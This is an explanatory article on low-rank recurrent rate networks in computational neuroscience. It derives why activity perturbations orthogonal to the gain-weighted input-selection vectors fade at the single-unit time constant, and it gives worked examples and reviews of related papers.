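# Why activity perturbations that miss a low-rank network's input-selecting vectors fade at the single-unit time constant

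## Recurrent networks, low-rank connectivity and perturbations

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units that receive one another's outputs as inputs, weighted by a table of connection strengths. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits, partly because the modeller knows every connection and every unit's activity, while recordings from an animal capture only a fraction of either. In a *low-rank* network, the table is structured so that the units affect one another only through a few patterns of activity, however many units there are. If a perturbation shifts the activity in a direction that the connections do not transmit, it should therefore fade as fast as it would if the units were unconnected.

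### The rate equation

The usual model is a rate network, in which each unit has a continuous level of activity and there are no individual spikes. For N units the equation is

τ dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + I

The vector x is a list of N numbers, where xᵢ is the total input current to unit i. The function φ turns that current into a firing rate. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear for small currents and flattens out at +1 and −1 for large ones. J is the connectivity matrix, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The i-th entry of Jφ(x) is therefore the sum of all the units' firing rates, each multiplied by the strength of that unit's connection to unit i. I is input from outside the network, such as a sensory stimulus.

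The remaining term, −x, is the *leak*. Without connections or outside input, the equation reduces to τ dx/dt = −x, and its solution, x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/τ), decays exponentially to zero. Activity falls to about 37% of its starting value after a time τ, 14% after 2τ, and 5% after 3τ. So τ, the *single-unit time constant*, measures how long a disturbance lasts in an isolated unit.

Connections can lengthen or shorten that time. Kleinfeld's lecture notes *Linear recurrent networks* (2022) work through the simplest case, one linear unit (φ(x) = x) that feeds its output back to itself with strength W. The feedback Wx cancels part of the leak, leaving −(1−W)x, so the time constant becomes τ/(1−W). With τ = 100 milliseconds and W = 0.99, activity decays with a time constant of 10 seconds. At W = 1.01, it grows without limit. Negative feedback shortens the time constant, and W = −1 would halve it from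 100 to 50 milliseconds.

The activity of a network of N units can move in N independent directions, and in principle each could receive its own amount of feedback. Low-rank connectivity restricts feedback to very few of them.

### Outer products and rank

The simplest low-rank matrix is the *outer product* of two vectors, a column m times a row nᵀ. Each entry is a product of one number from each vector, Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N, where dividing by N keeps the total feedback moderate as the network grows. For three units, take m = (2, 1, −1) and n = (3, −3, 1.5):

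```
            (  2 )                       (  2   −2    1   )
J = (1/3) · (  1 ) · ( 3  −3  1.5 )   =  (  1   −1    0.5 )
            ( −1 )                       ( −1    1   −0.5 )
```

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of n and every column is a multiple of m. The matrix is called *rank one* because it has only one independent row and one independent column.

With this matrix and linear units, activity of size 1 in the first unit alone, (1, 0, 0), produces the recurrent input (2, 1, −1), which is m. Activity of size 2 in the third unit alone, (0, 0, 2), produces the same recurrent input, although the two patterns share no active units. The pattern (1, 1, 0) produces no recurrent input. Units 1 and 2 both connect to all three units, but when they are equally active, their contributions cancel at every unit.

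A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such terms, each with its own pair of vectors:

J = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ, with r running from 1 to R

"Low rank" means that R is far smaller than N, so the connectivity matrix can be specified with far fewer numbers. For example, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic trained networks of 512 units in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*. An unrestricted matrix of that size has 262,144 entries, while a rank-one matrix needs only the 1,024 numbers in m and n.

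### What the vectors do

*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) set out the general framework, in which the vector n in each pair selects the inputs that matter and m fixes the resulting pattern of activity. Putting the rank-one form into the rate equation shows these roles. The recurrent input Jφ(x) becomes m multiplied by a single number, (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ), which is the overlap between n and the firing rates. The recurrent input therefore always lies along m and depends on the firing rates only through this overlap.

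Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to design a network by hand for a Go-Nogo task, in which an animal should respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. They represented the stimuli as random input patterns, set n equal to pattern A, and set m equal to the weights of the output unit. Stimulus A overlaps with n, so the connections generate activity along m and the output unit responds. Stimulus B is unrelated to A, so in a large network it has almost no overlap with n. Individual units can still react strongly to B, but the population activity mostly copies the input pattern and the output stays near zero.

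The amount of activity that the connections generate along an output vector is the *latent variable*, κ. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, derived its equation for any finite low-rank network. Suppose the outside input has a fixed pattern, the input vector I, multiplied by a strength u(t) that may change over time, and suppose that I is orthogonal to m. The activity then splits into two parts, x = κm + vI, which obey

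τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ)

τ dv/dt = −v + u(t)

The second equation is that of a lone unit driven from outside. Activity along the input vector follows the input with a lag of about τ, and the connections contribute nothing to it. The first has the same leak and, in addition, the recurrent term. All the feedback in the network therefore enters through κ. A rank-R network has R such variables, and with several input vectors there is one v for each. (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use κ for the overlap between n and the firing rates, which is the recurrent term in the first equation. In a steady state the two quantities are equal.)

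How long κ lasts depends on the overlap between n and m, because n can again select activity sent out along m. In the three-unit example, the overlap nᵀm/N is 0.5. This value takes the place of W in the single-unit case and gives a time constant of 2τ.

Papers use "left" and "right" in opposite ways for these vectors. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic call m the *right*-connectivity vector and n the *left*-connectivity vector, because m and n are right and left eigenvectors of the rank-one matrix. Beiran and colleagues and Valente and colleagues take m from the *left* singular vectors and n from the *right* ones, because singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of outer products with the column vector on the left. Both conventions are correct, but it is safer to name the vectors by function, with m as an *output vector* and n as an *input-selection vector*.

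### Perturbations and the prediction

A perturbation is a change imposed on the activity from outside. A *pulse* displaces the state once, from x to x + δ. A *sustained* perturbation is an extra input that stays on. A constant extra input to a lone unit moves it towards a new level with time constant τ and keeps it there while the input lasts. The activity fades only after the input stops, again with time constant τ. Stimulus B in the Go-Nogo network behaves this way, and the response to it persists while the stimulus is present even though the stimulus misses n.

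Suppose a low-rank network in a steady state receives a pulse small enough that φ is approximately linear around each unit's current activity. If the resulting displacement has zero overlap with every input-selection vector, it should decay as e^(−t/τ), regardless of the strength of the connections. Every unit returns in the same proportion, so the displacement keeps its shape. If the displacement does have a component along an input-selection vector, the connections turn that component into activity along the matching output vector, and the latent dynamics determine whether it outlasts τ, grows for a while, or disappears sooner than it would in isolated units. The input-selection vectors in this prediction are the n's with each entry multiplied by the slope of φ at that unit, because units whose φ is flat at their current activity pass on little of a small change.

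A perturbation orthogonal to the *output* vectors m can still overlap with the input-selecting vectors n, in which case the recurrent connections transmit it. The prediction therefore does not imply that such a perturbation fades quickly.

### Where the idea comes from

The contrast between one slow direction and many fast ones is older than the low-rank framework and comes from work on how the brain holds the eyes still. After an eye movement, the oculomotor integrator, a network in the brainstem and cerebellum, stores eye position as steady firing. According to Kleinfeld's notes, human gaze in the dark is stable for up to 20 seconds, nearly a hundred times the time constant of single cells. Most modellers proposed that feedback between neurons offsets the leak in single cells. Cannon, Robinson and Shamma (1983) proposed one of the earliest network models in *A proposed neural network for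 the integrator of the oculomotor system*. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence for an "attractor hypothesis" that the persistent patterns of activity form a line in the space of all possible patterns, and that activity that strays from the line returns to it.

Kleinfeld gives the linear version of the argument. When the weight matrix is symmetric, the activity separates into independent patterns, or modes, and a mode with eigenvalue λᵢ has the time constant τ/(1−λᵢ). An integrator needs one eigenvalue at 1 and the rest well below it. His example has two neurons that excite themselves and inhibit each other. If the second eigenvalue is zero, all the connections have strength one half, positive within each neuron and negative between the two. Activity in the pattern (1, −1) then feeds back at full strength and persists, while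 activity in the pattern (1, 1) produces no feedback and decays with time constant τ. A push of size 1 to the first neuron alone is the sum of (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The second part decays, so the pair ends up at (0.5, −0.5).

This circuit is a rank-one network with m = n = (1, −1), and the shared push is an orthogonal perturbation. The more realistic model in *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* (2000) also had an outer-product weight matrix, though its neurons were nonlinear and its feedback needed precise tuning.

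A network can have a line of persistent states without activity decaying quickly in every other direction. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, using models that share the same line but differ in how much the two sides of the brainstem excite themselves and inhibit each other. In the versions with mutual inhibition, activity pushed off the line returns to it. In the version with only self-excitation, the two sides are independent, and activity pushed off the line can stay where it is. All of these models are consistent with the persistent firing seen during normal behaviour. The fast decay therefore has to come from an assumption about the connections, such as low rank.

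The general framework comes from Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's 2018 paper in *Neuron*. They had noticed that several independently developed methods for building recurrent networks all produce low-rank matrices. Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, add one outer product for each item stored. Other methods feed an output unit back into the network, which is equivalent to adding a rank-one term. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied such terms on top of a random matrix and, unlike the symmetric integrator models, let m and n point in different directions, so it matters which of the two vectors a perturbation misses.

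Beiran and colleagues then showed that a rank-R network can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system if its units fall into enough populations with different connection statistics. The low-rank form thus restricts the latent dynamics very little, though it greatly restricts everything outside them. In 2022 Valente and colleagues analysed data by fitting low-rank networks to recorded or simulated activity. Their tests showed that the fit cannot recover the parts of n that are orthogonal to all the output and input vectors, because those parts have no effect on the network's ordinary activity. A perturbation that drives the network outside its ordinary range of activity could well overlap with those parts.

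More recent papers have complicated the association between low rank and slow, low-dimensional activity. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) describes linear networks whose rank-one structure suppresses inputs aligned with it, so aligned inputs produce weaker responses than unaligned ones. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from unconstrained, full-rank weight matrices, splits them into outer products by singular value decomposition, and rescales individual terms to find out what each contributes.

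## Why an orthogonal perturbation is not fed back

The recurrent input depends on the firing rates only through their overlaps with the input-selection vectors, so a perturbation can change that input only by changing at least one overlap. For a small pulse, this is enough to work out the whole time course.

### Linearizing around a steady state

Let x* be a steady state, where the leak, the recurrent input and the outside input cancel at every unit. A pulse moves the network to x* + δx. Subtracting the rate equation at x* from the rate equation at x* + δx removes the outside input and leaves

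τ dδx/dt = −δx + (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ[φ(x* + δx) − φ(x*)]

The equation is exact so far, and its square bracket is the change in the firing rates. If δx is small, the rate of unit j changes by roughly φ′(xⱼ*)δxⱼ, which is the unit's displacement multiplied by its *gain*, the slope of φ at xⱼ*. For the hyperbolic tangent, the gain is 1 at zero current, 0.42 at a current of 1 and 0.07 at a current of 2. The same small push therefore changes the rate of a unit at a current of 2 by about one-fourteenth as much as that of a unit at zero.

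Unit j's displacement now appears multiplied by its gain and by its entry in n. Merging those two factors gives the *gain-weighted selection vector* ñ, with entries ñⱼ = φ′(xⱼ*)nⱼ, and the equation becomes

τ dδx/dt = −δx + (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾(ñ⁽ʳ⁾ᵀδx)

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic write the same step by multiplying each column of the connectivity matrix by the gain of the corresponding unit. Column j holds the outgoing connections of unit j, so a low gain weakens the signals the unit sends but not those it receives. The gains therefore change the selection vectors but not the output vectors.

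In the three-unit example with n = (3, −3, 1.5), the pattern (1, 1, 0) produced no recurrent input because the contributions of units 1 and 2 cancelled. If the units are nonlinear and outside input holds unit 1 where its gain is one half, while the other two have gain 1, then ñ = (1.5, −3, 1.5). The pattern (1, 1, 0) now produces recurrent input, while (2, 1, 0) produces none.

### Why the displacement stays orthogonal

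If δx has zero overlap with every ñ⁽ʳ⁾, each term of the sum vanishes and only the leak remains:

δx(t) = δx(0)e^(−t/τ)

This holds at all later times because the overlaps stay at zero. The leak moves the state straight back towards x*, so the displacement shrinks without changing direction, which keeps its overlaps at zero.

The equation for the overlaps themselves confirms this. Writing qᵣ = ñ⁽ʳ⁾ᵀδx/N and taking the overlap of both sides of the linearized equation with each ñ⁽ʳ⁾ gives

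τ dqᵣ/dt = −qᵣ + Σₛ (ñ⁽ʳ⁾ᵀm⁽ˢ⁾/N) qₛ

Only the q's appear on the right-hand side, so if they all start at zero, they stay there. If just one starts above zero, it can raise the others, because the activity the connections produce along m⁽ˢ⁾ may overlap with a different selection vector. In a rank-five network, a perturbation that misses four of the five vectors can therefore excite all five latent variables.

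### Counting the modes

The linearized equation has N dimensions, and its solutions are combinations of *modes*, patterns that grow or decay without changing shape. Each mode has an eigenvalue, its growth rate, which is negative if the mode decays.

Every pattern orthogonal to all the ñ's is a mode with eigenvalue −1/τ. Orthogonality imposes R conditions on the pattern's N entries, so these modes span N − R dimensions, provided that the ñ's are linearly independent and so are the m's. In a network of 512 units, 511 dimensions decay with the single-unit time constant at rank one, and 510 at rank two.

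The other R modes usually consist of activity along the output vectors. Suppose the displacement is a combination of the m's with coefficients c₁ to c_R. The connections turn it into another combination of the m's, with coefficients that come from multiplying c by the R×R matrix of overlaps

Oᵣₛ = ñ⁽ʳ⁾ᵀm⁽ˢ⁾/N

If c is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λₖ, the feedback is λₖ times the displacement. It offsets a fraction λₖ of the leak, so the mode has the time constant τ/(1−λₖ). If λₖ is complex, the activity spirals and the real part of λₖ sets the time constant. Beiran and colleagues use the equivalent fact for the connectivity matrix, whose non-zero eigenvalues are those of the matrix of overlaps between the n's and m's. For a rank-two network of 1,000 units, the eigenvalues can therefore be calculated from a matrix with four entries instead of a million.

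In a rank-one network, the overlap matrix is the single number λ = ñᵀm/N, the *feedback strength*. The steady state is stable if λ is below 1. (Papers differ on whether they count the leak. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic leave it out of their stability matrix, so their condition for stability is that every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Beiran and colleagues include it, and their condition is a real part below 0.)

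The R latent modes can differ greatly between steady states. Beiran and colleagues show this for large tanh networks whose connectivity vectors come from a single zero-mean Gaussian distribution. In these networks, each real, distinct eigenvalue of the overlap matrix above 1, computed with all gains at 1, creates a pair of steady states with non-zero activity. At the pair created by λ₁, the units have moved away from zero and their gains have dropped, so the mode belonging to another eigenvalue λ₂ has the growth rate (−1 + λ₂/λ₁)/τ.

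In a rank-two network with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.5, the mode of λ₂ decays with a time constant of 4τ at the steady states of λ₁. At the steady states of λ₂, the mode of λ₁ grows with a time constant of 3τ, so those states are unstable. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) describes the same effect in networks whose connectivity also has a random part, where a steady state with a larger eigenvalue always destabilizes one with a smaller eigenvalue.

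Perturbations along the remaining N − 2 dimensions decay with time constant τ at all of these states, stable or not. The exact directions differ between states because the gains differ. A fast return from an orthogonal perturbation is therefore not evidence that the steady state is stable.

### The rank-one solution

With rank one, the equation for the overlap q = ñᵀδx/N does not involve any other variable:

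τ dq/dt = −(1−λ)q, so q(t) = q₀e^(−(1−λ)t/τ), where q₀ = ñᵀδx(0)/N

The recurrent input is m times q(t). Since q(t) is now known, each unit is simply a leaky unit with a known input. Multiplying the equation for δx by e^(t/τ) absorbs the leak, and integrating from the pulse to time t gives

δx(t) = e^(−t/τ)[δx(0) + m q₀(e^(λt/τ) − 1)/λ]

The term δx(0)e^(−t/τ) is the pattern the pulse imposed. It fades with time constant τ even if the perturbation overlaps strongly with ñ. The rest is activity the connections have generated since the pulse. It lies along m, whatever the shape of the perturbation, and its size is proportional to q₀. It starts at zero because the connections take time to build it up.

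For λ between 0 and 1, the generated activity rises and then decays with the latent time constant τ/(1−λ). As λ approaches 0, the fraction (e^(λt/τ) − 1)/λ approaches t/τ. When λ is negative, activity along m decays with a time constant shorter than τ. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* describes a related effect, in which recurrent input cancels outside input.

An orthogonal perturbation is the case q₀ = 0. The connections then generate nothing, and the imposed pattern is all there is.

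Many papers remove this imposed pattern from the model at the outset. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) fit low-rank networks to recordings and assume that the initial state and the noise both lie in the space spanned by the output vectors. R latent variables then describe the activity of all N units, which makes the fitting practical. The assumptions also exclude almost every direction that the orthogonal prediction covers, so testing the prediction on a network fitted this way requires simulating it in all N dimensions.

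Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, analyze the rank-one case with the *propagator*, the matrix that turns the state just after a pulse into the state at time t. For a general connectivity matrix, this is an infinite series of matrix powers. A rank-one matrix applied twice equals λ times itself, so every power in the series is a multiple of the same matrix, and the sum reduces to the formula above. They note that components orthogonal to the plane of the two connectivity vectors decay exponentially to zero. This is correct, but a perturbation only needs to be orthogonal to the selection vector to fade with time constant τ, even if it lies inside the plane.

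*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) gives a third version, for a linear rank-one network driven along a fixed input vector. The connections feed the network's latent variable in proportion to the selection vector's overlaps with the input and the output. For a unit-sized pulse along the input vector, these overlaps are q₀ and λ, respectively. The input affects the latent variable only through q₀, so it has no effect when q₀ is zero.

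### Worked examples

With τ = 100 ms and λ = 0.8, the latent time constant is 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 ms. For a displacement along m, q₀ is λ times the displacement's size, so the two exponentials with time constant τ in the solution cancel, and the displacement decays only with the latent time constant. The table compares its decay with that of an orthogonal displacement, with each displacement given as a percentage of its starting size.

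| Time after the pulse | Orthogonal to ñ | Along m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 37% | 82% |
| 300 ms | 5% | 55% |
| 500 ms | 0.7% | 37% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.005% | 14% |

Raising λ to 0.9 would double the latent time constant to 1,000 ms. After 300 ms, the displacement along m would be at 74% of its initial size, and the orthogonal displacement would be at 5%, as before.

Most perturbations have both a component orthogonal to n and a component that overlaps with it. In the three-unit network with linear units, where m = (2, 1, −1) and λ = 0.5, the latent time constant is 200 ms if τ = 100 ms. A pulse that moves units 1 and 2 by 1 each and a pulse that moves only unit 1 by 1 look the same in a recording of unit 1 at the moment of the pulse, but their effects then differ. The shared pulse (1, 1, 0) has no overlap with n, and after 200 ms the displacement is (0.14, 0.14, 0). The pulse to unit 1 alone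 has q₀ = 1, and after 200 ms the displacement is about (1.07, 0.47, −0.47). Unit 1 is then slightly further from rest than just after the pulse, and the other two units have also moved.

Splitting the pulse to unit 1 into modes explains the difference:

(1, 0, 0) = (4, 2, −2) + (−3, −2, 2)

The pattern (4, 2, −2) is twice m and decays with the latent time constant of 200 ms. The pattern (−3, −2, 2) has zero overlap with n and decays with the single-unit time constant of 100 ms. At the start, the two patterns cancel largely in unit 1 and completely in the other two units. As the orthogonal pattern fades faster, the slower one becomes visible.

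The example also shows how to find the part of a perturbation that fades with time constant τ. For non-zero λ, it is what remains after subtracting (q₀/λ)m from the perturbation. An ordinary perpendicular projection would instead subtract the component along ñ. That leaves a different pattern, and the subtracted component is in general a mixture of the two modes.

### What the derivation assumes

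The derivation rests on five premises. None of them is guaranteed in a trained network or a brain circuit.

- All units have the same leak. If unit 2 in the three-unit network had a time constant of 50 ms instead of 100 ms, the orthogonal pattern (1, 1, 0) would change shape as it faded. After 100 ms, the leak alone would leave unit 1 at 0.37 and unit 2 at 0.14. They would no longer cancel, and the connections would start to feed the difference back. How unequal can the units be before this matters?

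- The connectivity has exactly low rank. The random matrix in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's networks generally returns some input for every direction of displacement. When it is strong enough, it produces chaotic activity even without any low-rank structure. A weight matrix that is only approximately low rank may therefore keep an orthogonal perturbation alive, depending on the size of what the approximation leaves out.

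- The perturbation has zero overlap with every ñ. Someone who knows n but not the gains will aim at a slightly wrong direction, or a badly wrong one if many units are near saturation. A random displacement comes close without any aiming, since in a network of 512 units its typical cosine with a given ñ is about 0.04. Whether this is close enough depends on how much the feedback makes of the small overlap that remains.

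- The perturbation is small. A larger one changes the gains, and can alter the feedback even if its overlap with ñ is zero. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) gives an example with a rank-two network in which noise lowers the average gain and so weakens the feedback. When the activity is split into parts inside and outside the connectivity subspace, the outside part influences the inside part, and there is no influence in the other direction.

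- The operating point stays fixed. The vector ñ belongs to one steady state, and if the activity moves, the gains and ñ move too. A perturbation that was orthogonal at the time of the pulse could acquire an overlap while it fades. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) nevertheless extends the prediction to low-rank networks that sustain their own activity, where trajectories that start 0.00001 apart separate exponentially. Its argument is that these networks need not be chaotic, because perturbations orthogonal to a subspace with as many dimensions as the rank would still decay. Whether the decay survives a moving ñ depends on how far ñ turns within a few multiples of τ.

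## Orthogonal to which vectors?

Papers on neural networks use "orthogonal" relative to at least four references: the selection vectors, the output vectors, the principal components of the activity and the readout weights. The principal components are the directions along which recorded activity varies most, ranked by variance. The readout weights, w, combine the activity of all units into the network's output, such as a movement command. Only the selection vectors, weighted by gain, determine whether the connections feed a small perturbation back into the network.

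| Reference | Where it comes from | Effect of a small pulse orthogonal to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-weighted selection vectors, ñ | The connections and the gains | No change in recurrent input; decay with time constant τ |
| Output vectors, m | The connections | No component along m at first; the later effect depends on ñ |
| Principal components | Recordings of activity | The pulse looks unlike the network's usual activity; the later effect depends on ñ |
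| Readout weights, w | Connections to the output, or a regression of behaviour on activity | No change in output at first; the later effect depends on ñ |

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) offers a way to distinguish the roles of m and n. In a single feedforward layer, the input vectors set the directions in which activity moves, and the readout vectors determine which directions affect downstream units. A pattern orthogonal to every readout vector is "output-null", or private to the layer. Over time, a recurrent network behaves like a series of such layers, with m as an input vector and n as a readout vector. A perturbation orthogonal to n is therefore output-null for the network's readout of its own activity. It can still change the network's actual output, and a pattern that is null for that output can still drive activity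 through the recurrent connections.

### Output vectors and selection vectors

In the Go-Nogo network of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, n is the pattern of stimulus A, m is the vector of readout weights, and m and n are unrelated. The feedback strength λ is therefore close to zero at rest, where every gain is 1.

A small pulse along m moves the network in the direction that normally carries its response, so the output changes at once. The pulse then fades with time constant τ because m has almost no overlap with n. A small pulse along n has almost no component along m, so the output barely changes at first. The connections then generate activity along m, which grows and fades as (t/τ)e^(−t/τ) and peaks at t = τ.

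Unequal gains can change these results. Take two units with m = (1, 1) and n = (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If outside input halves the gain of the second unit, ñ becomes (1, −0.5) and λ rises from 0 to 0.25. With τ = 100 ms, a pulse along m then decays with a time constant of 133 ms instead of 100 ms, even though n and m are still orthogonal.

The distinction also applies to single units. A unit with a large entry in m and a zero entry in n follows the latent variable closely, so it would appear tuned to that variable in a recording, but its activity has no effect on the variable. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* describes a simulation that added 100 such units to a rank-two network that had learned to store two binary values. Random connections, with roughly twice the standard deviation of the structured ones, linked all the units. Perturbing the original units changed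 the stored values, but the network quickly returned to its original memory state after the added units were perturbed.

Networks that had learned only a memory task contained few, if any, units of this kind. The entries of n, m and the input vectors were strongly correlated across units, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.97. Even when m and n are this similar, they are not interchangeable, because if their cosine is 0.87, a perturbation exactly orthogonal to m can still have a cosine of up to 0.49 with n.

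These simulations use a slightly different equation, in which the nonlinearity acts on the summed input and the state variable is the firing rate r:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(Jr + I)

Here n acts directly on the firing rates, so a perturbation is orthogonal when nᵀδr = 0, without gain weighting. The same condition applies in the standard model if the experimenter measures the change in firing rates, because that change already includes the effect of the gains. For a displacement of the input currents x, orthogonality should be judged against the weighted vector ñ.

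### Principal components

Without noise, the activity x of a low-rank network stays in the span of the network's output and input vectors if it starts there. Pals and colleagues point out that this holds even when stimuli vary over time. The principal components of x therefore also lie in this span, but n may lie partly or entirely outside it.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* argues that in such models the directions of high variance coincide with the "coding" directions. This is reasonable if a coding direction is one from which an observer can read the latent variable, since that variable is the amount of activity along m. But the connections may select activity along a different direction.

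The equations invite the same mistake. Suppose a perturbation takes the network outside the span, so that x = κm + vI + x⊥, where x⊥ is the part orthogonal to m and I. This part obeys

τ dx⊥/dt = −x⊥

The component x⊥ fades with time constant τ, whatever its size and whatever n is. But x⊥ is also part of x, and the equation for κ contains nᵀφ(x), so x⊥ can change κ while it lasts. That change may persist long after x⊥ has gone. The fading of x⊥ is therefore the whole response to a perturbation outside the activity space only if the perturbation is also orthogonal to ñ.

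### Readout weights

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* compares networks trained on the same tasks with small or large readout weights. Training with small weights produced *aligned* networks, in which the largest principal components of activity generate the output, while training with large weights produced *oblique* networks, in which smaller components generate it. In a task with a rotating output, the two largest components explained 99% of the output variance in an aligned network and 0.5% in an oblique one.

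The experimenters then displaced the activity with a single pulse, either along the readout weights or along a leading principal component. In the aligned network, either pulse altered the later output. In the oblique network, the pulse along the readout weights caused a larger immediate jump, but the long-term output matched that of an unperturbed copy. An equally large pulse along the principal component shifted the phase of the rhythm.

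The pulse along the oblique network's readout weights disappeared quickly because the connections counteracted it, not because the readout weights are orthogonal to the selection vectors. Activity fluctuated less along the readout weights than along random directions, which in a large network have little overlap with any particular selection vector. If the readout weights had been orthogonal to the selection vectors, the fluctuations along them should have been about as large as along random directions. The paper attributes the difference to a negative feedback loop that develops during training and opposes displacements along the readout weights. Since an orthogonal perturbation also leaves no lasting effect, an experimenter has to measure the speed of the decay to distinguish the two cases.

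The same caution applies to the suppression of aligned inputs in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, where a weak response again indicates strong overlap with the connections.

Readout weights and principal components also point in different directions in the brain. In recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys turning a pedal by hand, *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* finds correlations of only 0.04 to 0.07 between the activity and the readout weights fitted to hand velocity. The correlations were 0.17 to 0.23 in brain-computer interface experiments, where the experimenters chose the readout weights and typically placed them among the leading principal components. Neither set of correlations measures the direction of the selection vectors.

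### Different factorizations, same condition

There are infinitely many ways to write J as a sum of outer products. Let the output vectors be the columns of a matrix M and the selection vectors the columns of a matrix S, so that J = MSᵀ/N. For any invertible R×R matrix A,

MSᵀ = (MA)(SA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new selection vectors, the columns of SA⁻ᵀ, are combinations of the old ones and span the same space. A pattern orthogonal to all the old vectors is therefore orthogonal to all the new ones. Gain weighting does not affect this, because it multiplies each unit's entry by the same number in every selection vector. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the condition is simply

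JDδx = 0

which does not mention the factors at all.

Orthogonality to *one* of several selection vectors does depend on the factorization. For example,

m⁽¹⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + m⁽²⁾n⁽²⁾ᵀ = m⁽¹⁾(n⁽¹⁾ + n⁽²⁾)ᵀ + (m⁽²⁾ − m⁽¹⁾)n⁽²⁾ᵀ

If the units are linear and the selection vectors on the left-hand side are n⁽¹⁾ = (1, 0, 0) and n⁽²⁾ = (0, 1, 0), the pulse (1, −1, 0) overlaps with the first selection vector on the left but not with the first one on the right. Both sides describe the same connections, which feed the pulse back. The pulse (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to both selection vectors on either side. The latent variables also depend on the factorization, so saying that a perturbation affects κ₁ but not κ₂ is meaningful only for a stated choice of vectors.

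Valente and colleagues choose the n's using the singular value decomposition, which makes them orthogonal to one another, but the gain-weighted ñ's generally aren't. For n⁽¹⁾ = (1, 1) and n⁽²⁾ = (1, −1), with gains of 1 and 0.5, the weighted vectors are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose overlap is 0.75. Subtracting a pattern's component along one ñ and then its component along the next can therefore bring back some overlap with the first. To construct a perturbation orthogonal to all the ñ's, one has to remove the pattern's projection onto their whole span at once.

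### Effective connectivity

In a linear rank-one network with a single input vector, where x = κm + vI, the recurrent input is

m(κ nᵀm/N + v nᵀI/N)

Any part of n orthogonal to both m and I has no effect on ordinary activity, so a fit to that activity cannot recover it. Valente and colleagues therefore define an *effective connectivity* by replacing each n with its projection onto the span of the output and input vectors.

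Low-rank networks were trained on four tasks and their activity was simulated. New networks of the same rank were then fitted to that activity. The table gives the quality of the fit, followed by the correlations between the original and fitted connections.

| Task | Fit to activity (R²) | Full connectivity | Effective connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Working memory | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
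| Context-dependent decision making | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The delayed match-to-sample task had the best fit to the activity but the worst recovery of the connections, so a close fit does not guarantee that n is right.

These networks use the hyperbolic tangent, for which the argument is only approximate. The firing rates φ(κm + vI) are not generally a combination of m and I, so they can overlap with the part of n orthogonal to both. This extra overlap averages to zero in the limit of infinitely many units if the entries of all the vectors are jointly Gaussian with zero mean. The recurrent input then has the linear form multiplied by an average gain, which depends on the lengths of m and I and the angle between them, but not on n. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* uses this result.

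The Gaussian argument needs more care when the units fall into several populations. Suppose n has an average overlap with I of +1 in one half of the units and −1 in the other half. These cancel, so the overlap would not appear in the effective connectivity. If a context signal lowers the average gain in the second half to 0.5, the network receives a net drive of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 times v. Valente and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in their context-dependent networks, where the context changes the gains of two populations in opposite ways. A part of n can therefore be ignored only if it is orthogonal to m and I within each population.

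Recording more responses to the same inputs does not solve the problem, because changing the inputs' time courses leaves the activity in the same span. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* constructs two linear networks with different connections but identical overlaps between the vectors that matter for the output. Their activity and outputs were identical, and noise in the input did not distinguish them. The difference appeared only when the networks began to learn. Pulses to single units could also have exposed it, since the response to a pulse depends on the individual entries of n and m.

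### A connection that only a perturbation reveals

Three linear units are enough to show the problem. Let m = (1, 0, 0), I = (0, 1, 0) and n = (a, b, c), with J = mnᵀ/3. The equations for the units are

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + (ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃)/3

τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u(t)

τ dx₃/dt = −x₃

If the network starts at rest, unit 3 stays silent for any input u(t). Recordings of units 1 and 2 can therefore determine a and b, but not c. Fitting n by gradient descent would leave c at its starting value, because changing c does not change the error.

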